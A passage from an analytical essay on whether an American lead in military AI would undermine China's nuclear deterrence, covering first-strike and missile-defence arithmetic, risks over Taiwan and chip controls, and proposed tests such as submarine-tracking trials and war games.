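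This holds only as long as the excluded state can still retaliate. Fearon says an AI leader would need either a first strike that disarmed its opponent or a nearly perfect defence, and he thinks both are unlikely. The strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, and nobody could rehearse it in full. The defence would invite cheap countermeasures such as decoys. Russia's worries about American missile defence have apparently already contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

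Suppose 20 of China's warheads survive a first strike and an American defence stops each one with a probability of 90%. The chance that it stops them all is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If AI improved the defence to 99%, that chance would rise to 82%, and Chinese leaders might reasonably doubt their ability to deter an attack. But if 200 warheads survived, the chance would fall to 13%. China could therefore restore deterrence by building more weapons if it had time, which is another reason a fast change in AI is more dangerous than a slow one.

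Mazarr expects the change to be slow and uneven, and he reports that Chinese experts do not currently foresee a sudden defeat. Rendall and his co-authors are less reassured, pointing out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to act in a crisis. They add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba to avoid a worse balance of power.

If Jervis and Fearon are right, China can live with an American lead, but the lead will give the coalition less leverage than Amodei's "robust military superiority" implies. If Kroenig is right, the lead is more valuable to the coalition and gives China more reason to prevent it. Supporters of a maintained gap therefore can't consistently promise American voters decisive power while telling Beijing that it has nothing to fear.

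The danger is probably greatest over Taiwan. Fearon accepts that an early lead in military AI could help a state take or hold territory that is not vital to its opponent, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could matter. Taiwan also makes most of the advanced chips that the American lead depends on. Chip controls reduce what China would lose if a war stopped that production, because it already cannot legally buy many of the best chips. An attack on Taiwan would damage the coalition's lead more than strikes on a few American data centres would, and it could start for reasons unrelated to AI.

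### Finding out before a crisis

The most useful evidence would show whether AI can threaten a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The US Navy could give its best AI systems all the data its sensors collect and see how often they find its own missile submarines. If the systems lost track of most submarines within hours, Fearon's argument would look strong even for a large gap. If they could follow nearly all of them for weeks, a lead in AI could become a lead in first-strike ability, and the commitment problem would return. But the Navy would keep the result secret, and Beijing would act on its own estimate.

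Researchers could test how officials would respond by running war games in which former Chinese and American officials play the excluded state. The games could vary how fast the gap was growing, whether that state's nuclear forces were secure, and whether inspectors could confirm that the leader had not begun a recursion. If players turned to sabotage mainly when their ability to retaliate was in doubt, the coalition could maintain a gap fairly safely by avoiding missile defence and submarine hunting. If they turned to sabotage whenever the gap kept growing, even with secure nuclear forces, a permanent lead would be dangerous in itself. Because players risk nothing in a game, differences between the versions would be more reliable than the total number of attacks.

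Chinese behaviour would provide the best evidence, though it would be hard to interpret. Preparations to disable American data centres would be a clearer warning than ordinary espionage, which China would carry out anyway. If such preparations increased after the November 2026 chip rule and eased when Washington allowed more sales, exclusion would probably be the cause. If they instead rose and fell with tensions over Taiwan, the chip controls would matter less than the risk of a war that both countries already fear.
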